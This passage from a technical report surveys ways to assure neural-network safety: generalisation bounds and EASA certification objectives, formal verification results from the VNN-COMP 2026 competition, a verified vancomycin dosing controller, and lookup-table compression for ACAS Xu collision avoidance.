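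Than and Phan propose bounds that leave the trained network unchanged, for developers who need the original. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) instead uses a surrogate, a second model whose error is easier to bound. Whenever the original is wrong, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two disagree. So if the surrogate's error is at most 5% and the models disagree on at most 2% of inputs, the original's error is at most 7%. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, which would suit the sign detector because unlabelled images are easy to collect. However, the resulting bound can never be lower than the surrogate's own.

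### Results for large language models

Language models have so many parameters that the counting bound is vacuous, but compression has produced non-vacuous bounds for them. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained one for LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, after reducing each parameter to 2 bits.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features a model uses, out of a fixed dictionary of patterns in its internal activity, instead of counting its parameters. Its bounds limit the average loss per token, in bits. A model that guesses uniformly at random has a loss equal to the logarithm of its vocabulary size.

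| Model | Calibration samples | Measured loss | Guaranteed loss | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

Gemma-2B gets a better bound than GPT-2 Small despite having over ten times as many parameters, so the guarantee does not worsen with size in this comparison. Part of the difference may come from Gemma-2B's smaller dictionary, which had 16,384 features against 24,576. The guarantee is still weak. A loss of 6.43 bits means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 86, as a geometric average, while the guaranteed 13.60 bits corresponds to about 1 in 12,400.

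Neither figure can be compared with a safety integrity level (SIL), because both are average losses, like those in the scaling laws, and an average loss does not determine how often a model gives a dangerous answer.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) keeps the language model fixed and applies PAC-Bayes bounds to the choice of prompt, the instruction that precedes the user's input, so the model's size does not affect the bound. A prompt of 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary takes at most 312 bits to encode. With 10,000 examples, the margin added to the observed error rate is then about 0.10. A prior that favours plausible prompts reduces the number of bits further. The examples must not have influenced the model's training, which is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet. Even if this is established, a margin of 0.10 reaches the SIL 1 limit with no observed errors.

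*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends such bounds to a newer training method, in which models learn from rewards for answers that a program can check.

### Objective LM-04 and its successors

In objective LM-04 of Issue 2, EASA asks applicants for quantifiable bounds on the generalisation gap, which it defines as the difference between the error during development and the expected error in operation. The applicant states a tolerance ε for the gap and a probability δ that the gap exceeds ε. Under objective LM-14, the applicant later checks the bound against the test data.

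EASA concedes that, for neural networks and other models of that size, the known methods usually give error bounds too high to be useful unless the applicant can collect far more training data than is reasonable. It does not rule out sharper bounds in the foreseeable future and mentions compression as one way to get them. Until then, applicants may use bounds from the testing phase that do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set in addition to the training data.

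LM-04 also has a timing problem, because the guidance places this objective in the preparatory stage, before training starts. At that point a developer can calculate a VC bound, which needs only the architecture and the number of examples. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds are better, but they depend on the result of training, so the developer cannot calculate them at that stage.

According to Christensen and colleagues, Proposed Issue 03 replaces LM-04 with two objectives, S-LM-06 for a bound stated in advance and SU-LM-14 for one established afterwards. They consider the bounds from learning theory still too loose to meet S-LM-06 for large networks. They meet SU-LM-14 by checking every input, which is possible only for a task with a complete table. For the sign detector, SU-LM-14 seems to allow a compression bound or a test-based one. But S-LM-06 would still require a bound before training,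 and nobody has a method that gives a useful one for a large network.

### What the MLEAP project found

To find out whether applicants could meet such objectives in practice, EASA commissioned a two-year project called Machine Learning Application Approval. EASA's *MLEAP*, the summary of the final report from May 2024, describes the work of three organisations, Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. They chose several published bounds and calculated them first for miniature models on small data sets, then for three aviation tasks:

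- transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of 10% wrong words
- finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy
- reproducing the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones

For moderately sized networks, some bounds on the gap were precise enough to give confidence that performance on the test data would persist. For deep networks, the bounds were inconclusive. The bounds also varied with the architecture, so success with one network did not predict success with another. These results agree with the arithmetic above, and they mean that the method does not yet work for applicants with the most interesting applications, such as camera-based detection.

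The consortium also warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who used one to choose between two networks would tend to choose the worse network. Because every bound rests on assumptions about the data, the consortium recommends supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and analysis of individual errors.

### From a bound to a hazard rate

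If a tight enough bound were available, it could supply the figure that Braband and Schäbe's proposal lacks. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) describe how this might work in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*. The developer trains the network, measures its errors in controlled experiments and calculates a generalisation bound. If the bound is too high, the developer adds data and starts again. Once it is low enough, the developer includes it in the hazard analysis along with the hardware's failure rate, and the total must not exceed a tolerable hazard rate.

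In the simplest case, let r be the number of situations per hour in which a wrong answer would be dangerous, e the limit on the error, and h the rate of dangerous hardware failures. The bound itself fails with probability δ, and in the worst case the network is then always wrong. So

hazard rate ≤ r·(e + δ) + h

Suppose that such situations arise once in 1,000 hours, the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the hardware's share is negligible. Then e + δ can be at most 0.0001. If each is set to half of that, the small δ adds little to the number of examples needed, but the small e adds a great deal. Even a network that compresses to 10,000 bits and makes no training errors would need about 139 million independent examples. The uncompressed network with 21,105 parameters would need 9.4 billion.

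Kaindl and Kramer argue that a safety case of this kind could be stronger than those for conventional software, since IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 do not require a failure probability for software. This is a fair point, but it depends on bounds accurate enough for the purpose, which did not exist when they wrote and still do not for large networks. They acknowledge that the bounds then available were wrong by orders of magnitude, but suggest that developers could already use some of them to choose between models.

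Repeating the procedure until the bound is low enough also weakens the guarantee. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a false bound, the chance that at least one of ten attempts does so could be up to 50%. Setting the maximum number of attempts beforehand and dividing δ by it corrects for this, and adds only 2.3 to the logarithm for ten attempts.

### Changed conditions, dependent samples and unequal harm

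An error bound applies to the conditions in which the samples were collected, which may differ from the conditions of use that a hazard rate describes. Suppose 1% of the sample images show snow, and the detector is wrong on half of those and on no others. Its error is 0.5%, so a bound of 1% is correct. In a week when 60% of images show snow, its error is 30%.

An engineer can allow for some change in the inputs by assuming that none becomes more than k times as common as it was in the sample. The error can then grow at most k-fold. In the example k is 60, so the bound rises from 1% to 60%. For a condition that never occurred in the sample, no finite k is large enough. Kaindl and Kramer illustrate the same difficulty by contrasting a Californian highway with an old Italian city. They suggest using separate models or distributions for different contexts, and a classifier that may decline to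 answer outside its domain. Engineers would then have to show that the system recognises the context correctly.

They note that their own procedure may also break the assumption that training data and data in normal use have the same distribution, because developers following it add edge cases and near misses to the training data. A developer who raises the share of snow images from 1% to 30% may well get a better detector, but its training error no longer estimates its error in normal use.

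The sample count n is misleading when samples depend on each other. A camera that takes 30 images per second records 50,000 of them in 28 minutes. If each sign appears in 100 nearly identical images, there are only about 500 independent examples, and the correct margin is ten times larger than the one the formula gives for 50,000. The developer cannot detect this mistake from the formula, because n is a number the developer enters.

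The bound also weights errors by how often they occur rather than by the harm they do. The MLEAP consortium raises this concern when it asks how the 5% of errors are distributed in a system that is 95% accurate. An inspection system that misses one in 20 small dents could have the same accuracy as one that misses every lightning strike.

A developer can bound the dangerous errors separately, but n then includes only the relevant examples. If one image in 100 contains a No Entry sign, a million images provide 10,000 examples for a bound on missed signs. The developer can instead weight each error by its harm. If the weights range from 1 for the mildest error to 1,000 for the worst, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin 1,000 times as large as for unweighted errors, and restoring the original margin takes a million times as many examples.

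## Proving properties of a trained network

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a stated set and needs no sample, whereas generalisation bounds limit how often a network errs on inputs that resemble a sample. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and a property that the outputs of a trained network with fixed parameters should have. A program called a verifier then tries to prove the property or to find a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose output violates the property. A proof holds however the developer arrived at the network's size, but the size can greatly affect how long the verifier takes.

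A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A safety case depends on soundness, because a false proof can lead people to deploy a dangerous network. A sound but incomplete verifier may return no answer, which wastes time but doesn't mislead anyone about the network's safety.

### A worked example

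Take a network with one input and two nodes,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

and suppose an engineer wants to prove that f(x) never exceeds 1.5 for x between 0 and 2.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x lies in [0, 2], the first node, ReLU(x), also returns a value in [0, 2]. The second node receives a value in [−1, 1] and returns one in [0, 1]. The difference therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property. To reach 2, the first node would have to return 2 while the second returned 0, and no single x produces both outputs. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two nodes as if they had separate inputs.

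The engineer can split the inputs at x = 1, where the second node becomes active. For x from 0 to 1, the second node returns 0 and f(x) = x. For x from 1 to 2, both nodes are active and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range is therefore [0, 1], which proves the property.

This works because the calculation keeps x and x − 1 as formulas, so x cancels. With intervals alone, the second half would give [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2]. Cutting that half into pieces of width h narrows the result to [1 − h, 1 + h], so proving that f(x) never exceeds 1.001 would take 1,000 pieces. For a network with ten inputs, there would be about 10³⁰ boxes of that width.

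Splitting at the bends creates two cases for each undecided node, meaning one whose input can be positive or negative, so n undecided nodes can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. In the example, only the second node is undecided, because x is never negative. Many combinations may be impossible. A single layer of 300 nodes with five inputs can produce at most about 20 billion of its 2³⁰⁰ combinations, because 300 flat cuts divide a five-dimensional space into no more regions than that. Few inputs and a small input set therefore make verification easier, even for a large network.

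### How verifiers search

One family of methods turns the network into constraints and asks a general-purpose solver for a counterexample. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical case distinctions with arithmetic. Mixed-integer solvers give each undecided node a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For a node with input z between −1 and 1 and output y, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ δ, y ≤ z + 1 − δ

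The constraints force y to be 0 if δ = 0 and to equal z if δ = 1. Both kinds of solver can give exact answers, but they may have to check a very large number of cases.

Linear bound propagation avoids splitting into cases by bounding each undecided node's output between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies below (z + 1)/2 and above αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the worked example z is x − 1, so the upper line is x/2 and f(x) is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. With α = 1, the lower line is x − 1 and f(x) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. Together, these bounds give the exact range without splitting. With α = 0, the upper bound would be only 2, so good verifiers search for the best slopes. The calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, but the gaps between the lines tend to accumulate from layer to layer.

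Branch and bound combines the two approaches. The verifier first computes linear bounds that are quick to compute. If they don't settle the property, it splits an undecided node or the input set into two cases, computes tighter bounds for each, and discards every case it has settled. For ReLU networks this method can be complete, because after enough splits every remaining case is a linear formula.

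The choice of method affects how large a network an engineer can use. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues note that SMT and mixed-integer methods scale poorly with network size. They extended linear bounds to a network's slopes, which some proofs about controllers require, and verified larger networks than the best SMT-based methods could.

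### Why the worst case is hard

No known method can quickly prove or refute a property for every ReLU network. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete: a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows why with a construction that turns a logical formula into a network that counts how many of the formula's clauses are true.

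A clause such as "A or B or not C" is true if at least one of its three parts is. The network represents each part by 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, adds the three numbers to get s, and computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), the function from the worked example, which turns any sum of 1 or more into 1. The network then adds the results for all the clauses, so its output can equal the number of clauses only if some choice of true or false for each variable makes the whole formula true. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 1,201 nodes besides the inputs. A verifier that was fast on all networks of this modest size would also quickly solve logic problems that can be extremely hard.

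Wurm's main new result, from September 2026, concerns networks whose parameters are uncertain, for example because radiation can flip bits in memory or because analogue hardware stores weights imprecisely. A node with fixed weights multiplies unknown values by known numbers, but if a weight is uncertain, the node multiplies two unknowns. Two such nodes in a row compute w₁·w₂·x, so verification involves polynomials instead of straight lines. Wurm proves that verification is then complete for ∃ℝ, a complexity class that contains NP and that researchers generally believe is harder. This is true even for networks without bends, which are easy to verify when their weights are fixed, and even if each parameter can vary only within a very narrow range.

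A proof about fixed weights does not apply to a network with a corrupted weight, and extending the proof to all possible corruptions may be impractical. It seems better to protect the stored parameters with conventional measures, such as error-correcting memory and regular checksums, whose effectiveness engineers already know how to assess.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

The best-known early success was Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLU nodes and split them into cases only when necessary. They applied it to ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, whose 45 networks each have five inputs and 300 ReLU nodes in six layers, or about 13,000 parameters. They checked ten properties, for example that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another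 aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition that still uses the same networks as a benchmark. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, for 186 instances in total. With a limit of 116 seconds per instance, three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, often needed only about two seconds. The counterexamples show that the networks break some of the properties their designers wanted.

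In the competition's main track, 13 tools tried 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of them (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 instances and found a counterexample in 1,182. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for a small text classifier to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

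| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Artificial lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
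| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Only two of the 13 tools could prove anything about the controller with 275 parameters, while four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves nearly all nodes decided. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not settle, 205 came from seven image-recognition benchmarks.

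Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a program from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its nodes are undecided. On a benchmark of such networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 instances, but another tool, Bright, proved only 58 of the 96 properties that hold.

Size still affects verification when other things are equal. Ladner and colleagues also report how the verifier α,β-CROWN performed on image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 test images per network and 1,000 seconds per image. The property being checked was that no change to the pixels within a fixed limit alters the network's answer. Widening the layers raised the share of unsettled cases from 6.6% to 14.3% for one pair of networks and from 2.4% to 4.0% for a second, while the share stayed at 1.3% for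 a third. A developer who enlarges a network to improve its accuracy may therefore lose proofs that were possible at the old size, and can find out only by running the verifier again.

### Can an assessor trust the verifier?

Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Not all of these errors were false proofs. Agate, a new tool, made 955 errors, largely because of a bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. SobolBox only samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer calls its positive results "high-confidence but unsound". Even α,β-CROWN made one error, on a benchmark that deliberately includes hidden counterexamples.

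False proofs can also go unnoticed, since the organisers usually do not know the right answer. They accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. Many of ACT's proofs probably have no independent confirmation, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

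The second-place tool, vibecheck, settled 3,108 instances without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. This shows that a capable verifier now takes much less work to build, but a clean competition record does not prove that a verifier is sound, whoever wrote the code. An assessor could ask for the same result from two independently developed tools. A better solution is for the verifier to write out its full proof, so that a much smaller program can check every step. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

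### Networks inside a control loop

A proof about a single output is often not enough for a controller, because each output changes the next input, so the engineer has to show that the whole system stays safe over time. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and encloses the network's outputs for that set. It then uses the equations of the controlled process to enclose the states that can follow, and repeats. Each enclosure includes some states that can't occur, and the next step starts from all of them. If this widens the set by 5% per step, the set is about 130 times too wide after 100 steps.

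In *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, Evans and Armellin (2026) reduce this widening for spacecraft controllers. They describe the outcome, such as the closest approach to a target, as a polynomial in the starting state, and add an error bound for the terms it omits. If the bound is too large, they split the set of starting states. For a polynomial of order 5, halving the size of the set divides the bound by 2⁶ = 64. They demonstrate the method on a simplified rendezvous and on a transfer from Earth to Mars.

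A barrier certificate proves that a system stays safe without following it step by step. It is a function B of the state that is positive for all unsafe states, zero or negative for all starting states, and decreasing over time wherever it equals zero. The system can then never become unsafe, because B would have to rise through zero, where it is always decreasing. Suppose that a quantity x changes at a rate of −x, starts between −1 and 1, and is unsafe at 2 or more in either direction. Then B = x² − 2 is a barrier certificate, because it is at least 2 for unsafe states, is at most −1 for starting states, and falls at a rate of 4 where it equals zero.

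For complicated systems, engineers can train a second neural network to serve as B. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) build the proof into the training. Their loss covers whole sets of states instead of sample points, and a loss of zero proves all three conditions. The adequate size of this second network is also unknown beforehand, but a poor choice is harmless because training then fails to produce a proof.

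### Vancomycert: from one dose to any number of doses

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) combines a proof about a neural network with a proof about the process the network controls. The network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network's five inputs are the current concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU nodes and one output, the dose, for a total of 9,089 parameters. The goal is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit, however many doses the patient receives.

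They model the body as a single volume V that absorbs the drug at a rate kₐ and eliminates it at a rate kₑ. A dose D then adds the following concentration after a time t:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

This rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. With illustrative values of kₐ = 1 and kₑ = 0.1 per hour, the peak comes after 2.6 hours and equals 0.774·D/V. The network therefore has to satisfy

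c + 0.774·(dose)/V ≤ limit

for every current concentration c up to the limit. If V is 50 litres, the limit is 40 milligrams per litre and c is 30, the dose can be at most 646 milligrams. The exponentials have become a constant, so the condition is linear in c and the dose, and a verifier can handle it. Sirman and colleagues express it in a specification language called Vehicle, which passes it to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex.

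A proof in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, extends the result from one dose to any number. The interval between doses must be at least as long as the time a dose takes to peak. When the next dose is given, the contributions of all earlier doses are therefore falling, and their total never again exceeds its current value c. The new dose adds at most its own peak, and the network's property guarantees that c plus this peak stays within the limit. The same reasoning applies to each later dose.

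The proof in Rocq does not refer to the network's parameters and applies to any function with the required property. This is useful when the adequate size is unknown, because a developer can replace the network with a larger one and repeat only the Marabou step, without redoing the argument about the patient.

The result has several limits:

- The property rules out overdoses, but a network that gave almost no antibiotic would satisfy it too. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.
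- The constants describe one patient. If V were really 40 litres, the dose of 646 milligrams would raise the concentration by 12.5 instead of 10 and break the limit.
- The model assumes an oral dose, whereas doctors normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip, because the gut hardly absorbs it.
- The printed theorem adds up only the drug from the controller's own doses. The same reasoning also covers drug already in the blood, provided that its concentration is falling and the measured c includes it.
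- Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an assumption, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof.

Above 99% of the limit, the verified property requires the dose to be smaller than a tiny value ε, but not exactly zero. The argument assumes that such a dose is zero, so the equipment that delivers the drug must deliver none when the dose is below ε.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers

The main standard on such proofs is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its three steps are to model the system precisely, state the requirement mathematically, and apply a method that gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. It covers solvers, abstract interpretation (the family that includes interval arithmetic), reachability analysis and model checking, and has clauses on using them during design, validation,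 deployment and operation.

The standard groups properties under four headings. Stability is whether the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity is how much it varies. Relevance ranks the inputs by their effect on the output, and reachability is whether an agent can get into a given set of states. A developer must also define the domain by clearly stated attributes, such as the size of a face in an image.

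The ISO/IEC standard distinguishes local properties, which concern inputs near one test input, from global properties, which cover all possible inputs. One local property is that a picture of a car is still classified as a car when rotated by up to 5 degrees. Local properties are easier to state, but a proof for one picture does not extend to others. The standard acknowledges that formal methods can be hard to scale. It covers robustness, so a developer who follows it still has to show that the network's answers are correct.

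### Does the property capture safety?

A verifier proves only the property it is given, and an engineer has to justify separately that this property makes the system safe. For ACAS Xu, each of the ten properties covers only some situations, so a network could satisfy them all and still give bad advice in situations they don't cover. Where a complete reference table exists, the property can be that the network agrees with the table. A limit on how quickly the output can change can extend the result to inputs between the table's entries. For Vancomycert, a second property could set a minimum dose for patients who are clearly ill.

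Images are much harder, because the sign detector has neither a table nor a rule about pixels. There are 256²⁷⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁵⁰⁰, possible images of just 30 by 30 pixels in three colours, and almost none of them show anything recognisable. Engineers therefore fall back on local robustness. They take a correctly labelled image and try to prove that no small change to its pixels alters the answer.

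The results were weak on the competition's traffic-sign benchmark, which has three networks that classify German road signs. The best network is 96% accurate on ordinary test images. Each of the 45 properties allows every pixel value to change by up to a set limit, which ranges from 1 to 15. No tool proved any of the properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Other sign classifiers might do better, because almost all the weights in these networks are restricted to +1 and −1, but the result is a reason not to treat accuracy on ordinary images as evidence of robustness.

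Even successful proofs can cover only extremely small changes. One benchmark concerns a robot that recognizes indoor objects from a moving camera. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 instances, 93 of them with proofs, but the benchmark uses camera movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. For an aircraft taxiing towards a sign, a proof covering a hundredth of a millimetre would apply to less than a millionth of a second of movement.

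Another approach replaces the pixels with a few meaningful quantities. In a benchmark based on a controller for a taxiing aircraft, a second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing variations in the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs, and nine tools settled all 60 instances. The properties can therefore cover a whole range of positions instead of only images close to one photograph. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Testing is again needed to show that these include everything the real camera may record, such as glare or snow.

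### Real arithmetic and floating point

Most proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds every result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves the number unchanged, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The output can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which may differ between processors. These differences are usually tiny, but they can change the network's answer when its output is very close to a threshold.

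To deal with this, the competition's organisers run each proposed counterexample through one fixed version of a reference program. If the program's output breaks the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that proposed the counterexample gets full points, but its answer no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule of this kind can decide borderline cases independently of the software that runs the network.

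A developer can handle rounding by proving a slightly stronger property. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.001, a proof that the exact output stays below 0.999 shows that the computed output stays below 1. The worst-case rounding error grows with the number of additions, so a larger network needs a wider margin. Alternatively, the verifier can include rounding in its bounds, as the tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. A verifier could in principle reason exactly about the machine's arithmetic, but Wurm cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that this can make the problem even harder.

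### Large models and compact proofs

None of these methods comes close to proving useful properties of a large language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts, and a property such as "the answer is not dangerous" has no mathematical definition. Some researchers hope to make proofs shorter by first working out how a model does its task.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method called compact proofs. Researchers write a program that uses a model's weights and an explanation of how the model works to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. A good explanation should give a high bound with little computation, so the method also tests the explanation.

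*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests whether understanding how a model works can shorten proofs about its performance, using small transformers that find the largest number in a list. If there are 64 possible numbers and each list has four places, checking every list means running the model 64⁴, or about 17 million, times. If the explanation shows that the model effectively compares numbers in pairs, a proof might need to examine only the 64² = 4,096 pairs and bound the effect of everything else. The paper reports preliminary evidence that such understanding shortens proofs.

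These transformers have one layer and lack components that every large language model has. The main obstacle was that an explanation never accounts for all of a model's behaviour. The proof must assume the worst case for each unexplained part, and these allowances compound until the guarantee becomes weak. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. This might work for larger models, but the result would no longer be a proof. Even a successful compact proof would limit only an average error rate.

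### Proofs about software

AI systems now also write machine-checked proofs about ordinary software, for example that a program cannot read or write outside its permitted memory. Such a proof could show that the short program that runs a network does its arithmetic correctly and never crashes. It would not be a proof about the trained network because, like full code coverage, it would hold just as well for random weights.

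Proving the program correct is worthwhile because a fault in it could invalidate everything else the developer has shown. Proving that a verifier is sound would be especially valuable, since one proof would support all its later results. But a proof about the program cannot show that a network detects signs or advises pilots correctly, because that behaviour depends on the weights.

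## Checking a network against a known reference function

Sometimes engineers already have a table or program that gives the correct output for every input, but it needs too much memory or runs too slowly for the intended equipment. They then train a network as a smaller or faster copy. This is the easiest case for safety assurance because the reference is a complete specification, and if the number of possible inputs is finite, a computer can check the network's output against the reference for every one.

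### The ACAS X tables

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that the FAA began developing to replace the system that large passenger aircraft carry. ACAS Xa, for airliners, advises climbing or descending, and ACAS Xu, for drones, can also advise turning. The designers modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which gives the probabilities of what the aircraft will do next after each possible piece of advice. A computer used this model to calculate the expected penalty for each piece of advice in each situation and stored the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the lowest penalty.

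The tables are too large for the aircraft's computers. Christensen and colleagues report that the raw output takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after a 180-fold reduction, the horizontal ACAS Xu table exceeds 2 GB and requires a computer with at least 4 GiB of memory, while recent flight management computers have about 512 MB. The 45 networks that *Reluplex* (2017) verified were an attempt to solve this problem, and they need less than 3 MB.

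Those networks only approximate the tables. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of them with the tables at every relevant grid point. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of cases where the tables' advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of cases where it was to turn. Some disagreement may come from changes to the tables, since the networks date from an early prototype of ACAS Xu. Even so, if most grid points need no action, high average agreement can hide frequent disagreement about turns.

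### Networks with a list of exceptions

A Safety Net keeps the network and adds a list of the cases the network gets wrong. Before the system enters service, a computer compares the network with the table and, wherever the two differ, stores the table's advice in the list. In flight, the system checks the list first and runs the network only if the current situation is not on it.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design for horizontal advice. It divides the input space into boxes with a grid point at each corner. The network passes a box if every piece of advice it can give inside the box is also the table's advice at one of the corners. For 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advice at all corners, so the network must give that advice throughout the box to pass. Boxes it fails go on the list.

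A fast but incomplete verifier went through 304,000 boxes, which covered only one pair of aircraft speeds, in about a quarter of an hour. Two slower tools, one of them Reluplex, needed another 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it left undecided. Covering all combinations of speeds would require about 36.8 million boxes, and at the same pace the slower tools would run for eight to ten months. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) builds a safety argument around this system.

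Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), replaced the proofs with a comparison of network and table at every grid point. They used simplified open-source versions of the two systems, called HCAS for horizontal and VCAS for vertical advice. HCAS has 40 tables and VCAS has nine, with one network for each table. After training, they ran each network on every grid point of its table and stored a list of the points where its advice differed from the table's. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and then consults this list. The method needs no verifier and works for any architecture, but it doesn't check how the network behaves between grid points, which the box proofs cover.

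### The DLR sweep and the final sizes

To keep the list short, Christensen and colleagues searched for the best architecture by trial. They combined four depths (2, 3, 5 and 7 hidden layers), five widths (25 to 200 nodes per layer), three activation functions and two ways of encoding the output, and trained each combination five times, for a total of 600 runs per table. The typical result hardly improved beyond 50 to 100 nodes per layer, while the variation between runs grew. Using more than five layers made the typical result worse.

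The network's training target affected its error rate more than its width did. Training a network to learn only which advice is best, instead of the score of every piece of advice, reduced the typical share of wrong points by a factor of at least ten, particularly for small networks. ReLU also did better than the two alternatives, LeakyReLU (which keeps a small slope for negative inputs) and GELU (a smooth curve of similar shape). Christensen and colleagues suggest that ReLU's sharp bends suit a table whose advice changes abruptly.

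They also suspect that the angles in HCAS cause avoidable errors. Bearings of −180° and +180° are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of the input range. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine would remove this jump, although they have not yet tried it.

The final systems use the best of the five runs for each table. Selecting by test score is harmless here because the test covers every grid point, so a run can't score well through a lucky sample of test points.

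| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 3 layers of 100 nodes | 9, with 5 layers of 100 nodes |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems fit into 512 MB and return a result in less than 50 microseconds on an ordinary processor, while ACAS X updates its advice about once a second.

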